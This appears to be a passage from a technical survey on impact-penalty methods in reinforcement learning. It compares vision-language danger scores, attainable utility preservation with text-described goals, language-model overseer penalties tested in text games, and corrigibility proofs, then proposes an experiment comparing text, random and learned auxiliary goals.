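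Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used text descriptions of danger to score camera images from driving simulators. A frozen copy of CLIP compared each image with four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The agent earned a bonus for matching the safe captions, and a high average danger score was supposed to strengthen the penalty for collisions. The paper reported one example in which the danger score rose several steps before a collision. In medium traffic, the share of severe episodes, in which the collision cost exceeded four times the allowed amount, fell from 41 to 26 per cent.

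The same researchers later found that this explanation was wrong. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested the scores in a racing simulator and found that none rose before collisions. The danger score also had almost no effect on the collision penalty. Severe episodes fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the hardest traffic setting but rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest. They did not change detectably in medium traffic, where the first paper had reported its success.

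A month later, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, audited what the score was measuring. They scored recordings of agents that had never received the score, so the agents' driving could not have adapted to it. The difference between the safe and dangerous scores fell about 20 steps before contact. But a confidence value based on that difference fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far away and by only 0.34 when it was close.

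The captions' meaning mattered little. Negating all four safe captions reduced the drop only from 0.53 to 0.51 standard deviations, though with captions about unrelated scenes the score rose instead. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how much an image looked like a car on a racetrack, the scene most of the captions share. A car that has drifted off course looks less like that scene and may also be about to crash.

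They then trained new agents to test whether the score's response to the image mattered. One group received a constant instead of the changing confidence value, and another received values replayed from a different episode.

| Confidence value used in training | Severe episodes |
|---|---|
| No vision-language score | 28.1% |
| Calculated from the current image | 19.2% |
| Constant | 17.6% |
| Replayed from another episode | 21.0% |

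The constant did about as well as the real value, so the improvement did not depend on CLIP detecting danger. An experiment with text goals could easily be misread in the same way if the penalty simply made the agent less active or happened to guide its training.

### Named harms and named abilities

These driving and grid-world systems penalize a bad outcome, whereas AUP with text goals penalizes changes in the agent's ability to reach a good one. Suppose some plants will die in 50 steps unless the robot waters them, and one watering keeps them alive permanently. A direct penalty subtracts 1 for each step in which "the plants are dead" is true. AUP uses the auxiliary goal "the plants are alive", which gives a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring small differences in travel time, the total penalties are as follows.

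| What the robot does | Direct penalty | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waters the plants early | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the plants | 60.5 | 0 |
| Throws away the only watering can | 60.5 | 60.5 |

The direct penalty makes watering the plants a second task. It also gives a robot no reason to keep the can if it isn't going to water them. AUP leaves watering the plants to their owner but immediately penalizes the loss of the can. Which is better depends on the job. A robot looking after an empty house should water the plants, while one delivering a parcel should leave the can alone.

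Unlike AUP, a direct penalty also gives the robot a reason to interfere with people. If a resident decides to let the plants die, the robot can avoid a penalty of 60.5 by watering them against the resident's wishes.

The methods differ most on harms that nobody listed. Suppose the robot permanently jams the kitchen door from outside, and no sentence mentions doors. Direct penalties don't apply, because none of the listed harms has happened. AUP can still register the damage through a goal such as "the dishes are washed". If washing them would take about 20 steps, jamming the door reduces that goal's value from about 81 to zero.

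But the jammed door would not affect the goal "the vase in the kitchen is intact", because the vase stays intact whether or not the robot can reach it. Goals that are already met may therefore protect little beyond what they name. A list meant to cover unlisted harms should also include goals that take some work to achieve, even though the robot will never pursue them.

### Language-model judges in the AUP formula

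The closest published system is Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method that Overman and Bayati introduced in 2026. For an action $a$ and a cautious default action $a_0$, it calculates

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where each $q_i$ is an overseer's score. The agent picks the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each step, the method adjusts the strength of the penalty:

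$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the observed violation, $\alpha$ is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Overman and Bayati tested it in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which players face moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions from 0 to 10 for harm prevention, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted ethical violations in 13 categories.

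In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the violation rate fell from 21.5 per cent without oversight to 10.9 per cent with a target of 10 per cent, while the average reward fell only from 54.0 to 49.0. This looks like good evidence for text goals because the concerns are named, the scores come from pretrained models, and the penalty has the same form as AUP's.

However, violations would probably have fallen even with much worse overseers. The default action was the one with the fewest violations, and the same violation counts controlled $\lambda$. If violations exceed the target, $\lambda$ rises until the agent chooses the default more often. The proof that this works requires only that the penalty for every other action is above zero, and random numbers would meet that condition as long as they differed between actions.

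Better overseers should instead allow more reward at the same violation rate. A rough benchmark is to choose at random, before each game, between playing without oversight and always taking the default action. Always taking the default action gave a reward of 35.0 with no violations, so a mixture with a violation rate of 10.9 per cent would have an average reward of 44.6. The table gives the same comparison for the other targets and for a second game.

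| Game | Target | Violations | Reward | Reward from a random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 44.6 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 46.2 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 5% | 6.1% | 316.2 | 287.6 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 | 300.6 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 15% | 12.0% | 343.3 | 324.0 |

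The method beat the mixture in five of the six cases, which suggests that the overseers' scores carried useful information. This evidence is weak because each setting had only ten runs and results differed widely between runs. The result also does not show that naming the concerns helped, because Overman and Bayati did not compare the five overseers with five unnamed or random ones.

Each score also covers a single action, so an overseer will miss that stealing a key strands a companion three scenes later unless it predicts this from the text.

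Taking absolute differences makes less sense for such scores. Suppose keeping quiet is the default and scores 5 for honesty, while confessing a mistake scores 9 and lying scores 1. Confessing and lying then receive the same penalty. In AUP, penalizing gains discourages the agent from gaining power, but a high honesty score only means that the judge approves of the action.

An appendix compares the method with the original AUP. In a grid world where the number of animals changes with the seasons, an agent has to reach a goal without entering occupied squares. Both methods used exact Q-values for eight hand-written goals, one per species. At almost the same violation rate, about 23 per cent, the method's adjustable penalty earned a reward of 70, while AUP's fixed $\lambda$ earned 62. The adjustable penalty also gave much more consistent violation rates.

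Since the auxiliary goals were identical, the experiment tests only how to set $\lambda$. The eight goals also exactly match the eight species whose harm the researchers measured, so the experiment provides no evidence about harms missing from a list.

### Proofs that allow almost any goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP as one of five objectives for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent may not know the true state of the world, so the penalty compares its current belief $b$ with its predicted belief $b'$ after acting:

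$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u_i(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u_i(S)\big]\Big|.$$

Each $u_i$ is an auxiliary goal with values between 0 and 1. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that a vase is whole and expects this to fall to 5 per cent after an action, the expected value of "the vase is intact" changes by 0.85. This one-step version compares the goals' expected values rather than their attainable utilities, although a goal can describe an ability. Nayebi's main example is whether the off-switch would still work if a person used it.

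Nayebi's proofs require only that the auxiliary goals be sufficiently different from the agent's other objectives. Goals described in sentences could meet this condition, and so could random goals, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. An agent with zero penalty has left the expected values of the chosen goals unchanged, but it may still have caused damage that does not affect any of those values.

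The choice of goals affects how large the safety weight has to be. If task rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the agent can gain at most $2B$ by causing harm. For a penalty of size $c$ to outweigh that gain, its weight must be more than $2B/c$ times the weight on the task. With 30 goals and $B=1$, a harm that takes one exact score from 1 to 0 has $c=1/30$, so the ratio of the weights has to exceed 60. If the score only falls from 0.28 to 0.22, as a similarity score might, the ratio has to exceed 1,000. The guarantee can still hold with weak scores, but only with a weight that makes the agent extremely sensitive to any error in them.

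### The missing comparison

The missing experiment would compare random, learned and text goals on the same harms, including harms that the text goals don't mention. SafeLife is poorly suited to this because a goal like "the green cells are unchanged" would describe the only thing its safety score measures. A simulated home would be better because it could include many kinds of damage and ordinary objects that a pretrained model can recognise.

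To keep the comparison fair, designers could represent text, random and learned goals as directions $w$ in one embedding space, where the reward for a state $s$ with image embedding $x(s)$ is $x(s)\cdot w$. A text goal would be the difference between the embeddings of a sentence and its opposite. A random goal would be a random direction, and a learned goal would be one of the directions along which recorded images vary most. After rescaling, designers could use the same value-learning method for all three, so a difference in side effects would be less likely to come from one group having better Q-values. The original SafeLife method, with its learned image code, should be another baseline.

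In Tetteh and Fleming's driving audit, a text-based score dropped more before collisions than scores from any random direction they tried in the same embedding space. But it did not outperform two simple image properties, pixel variance and edge density. Goals based on such properties would therefore be a useful extra group. The informative camera angle also differed between simulators, so the experiment should use several cameras.

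One team should write the sentences and another should choose the harms, and neither should see the other's list until both are final. An independent judge can then sort the harms by whether any sentence names them. Text goals will probably do well on the named harms, but the unnamed harms matter more because random goals might protect things that nobody thought to write down.

For each harm, the simulator should offer a harmful shortcut and a safe route, and the researchers should vary how much longer the safe route is. The longest detour the agent accepts shows how strongly the penalty protects against that harm. In each condition, the researchers could choose the largest $\lambda$ that keeps, say, 90 per cent of the task reward earned without a penalty. They should set $\lambda$ on separate levels, without looking at the harms. Adjusting $\lambda$ in response to observed damage, as Overman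 and Bayati do, would hide differences between the goals.

Several other comparisons would help to explain the result.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Relevant sentences and unrelated sentences | Does the meaning of the goals matter? |
| Scores from the encoder and exact scores from the simulator | How much protection do recognition errors remove? |
| Text goals in AUP and the same concerns as direct penalties | Is attainable utility worth the cost of estimating it? |
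| Real penalties and penalties replayed from another episode | Would any penalty of this size reduce damage? |

The experiment would need far more harms than the five in the original grid worlds. Suppose random goals protect against 60 per cent of unlisted harms and text goals against 75 per cent. By a standard calculation, each condition needs about 150 independent harms for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Using the same harms in every condition could reduce the number somewhat.

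Training an agent on this many goals looks feasible. Baumli and colleagues trained a single agent on thousands of language goals, and *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024) used 256 tasks to test policies that take a text embedding as input. Learning accurate values over a whole long task is harder, so *SeeQ* (2026), which trains language-conditioned Q-functions for robots, estimates only the reward still to come from the current subtask. If the goal is "the dishes are washed", the current subtask might be picking up a sponge. Breaking the tap would not change that subtask's value, so AUP would not penalize the damage.

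A first version could avoid both problems by using grid worlds small enough to calculate every Q-value exactly and using the simulator to determine whether each sentence is true. This version would not test pretrained models, but if accurately scored text goals prevented no more unlisted harms than random goals did, there would be little reason to build the version with cameras.
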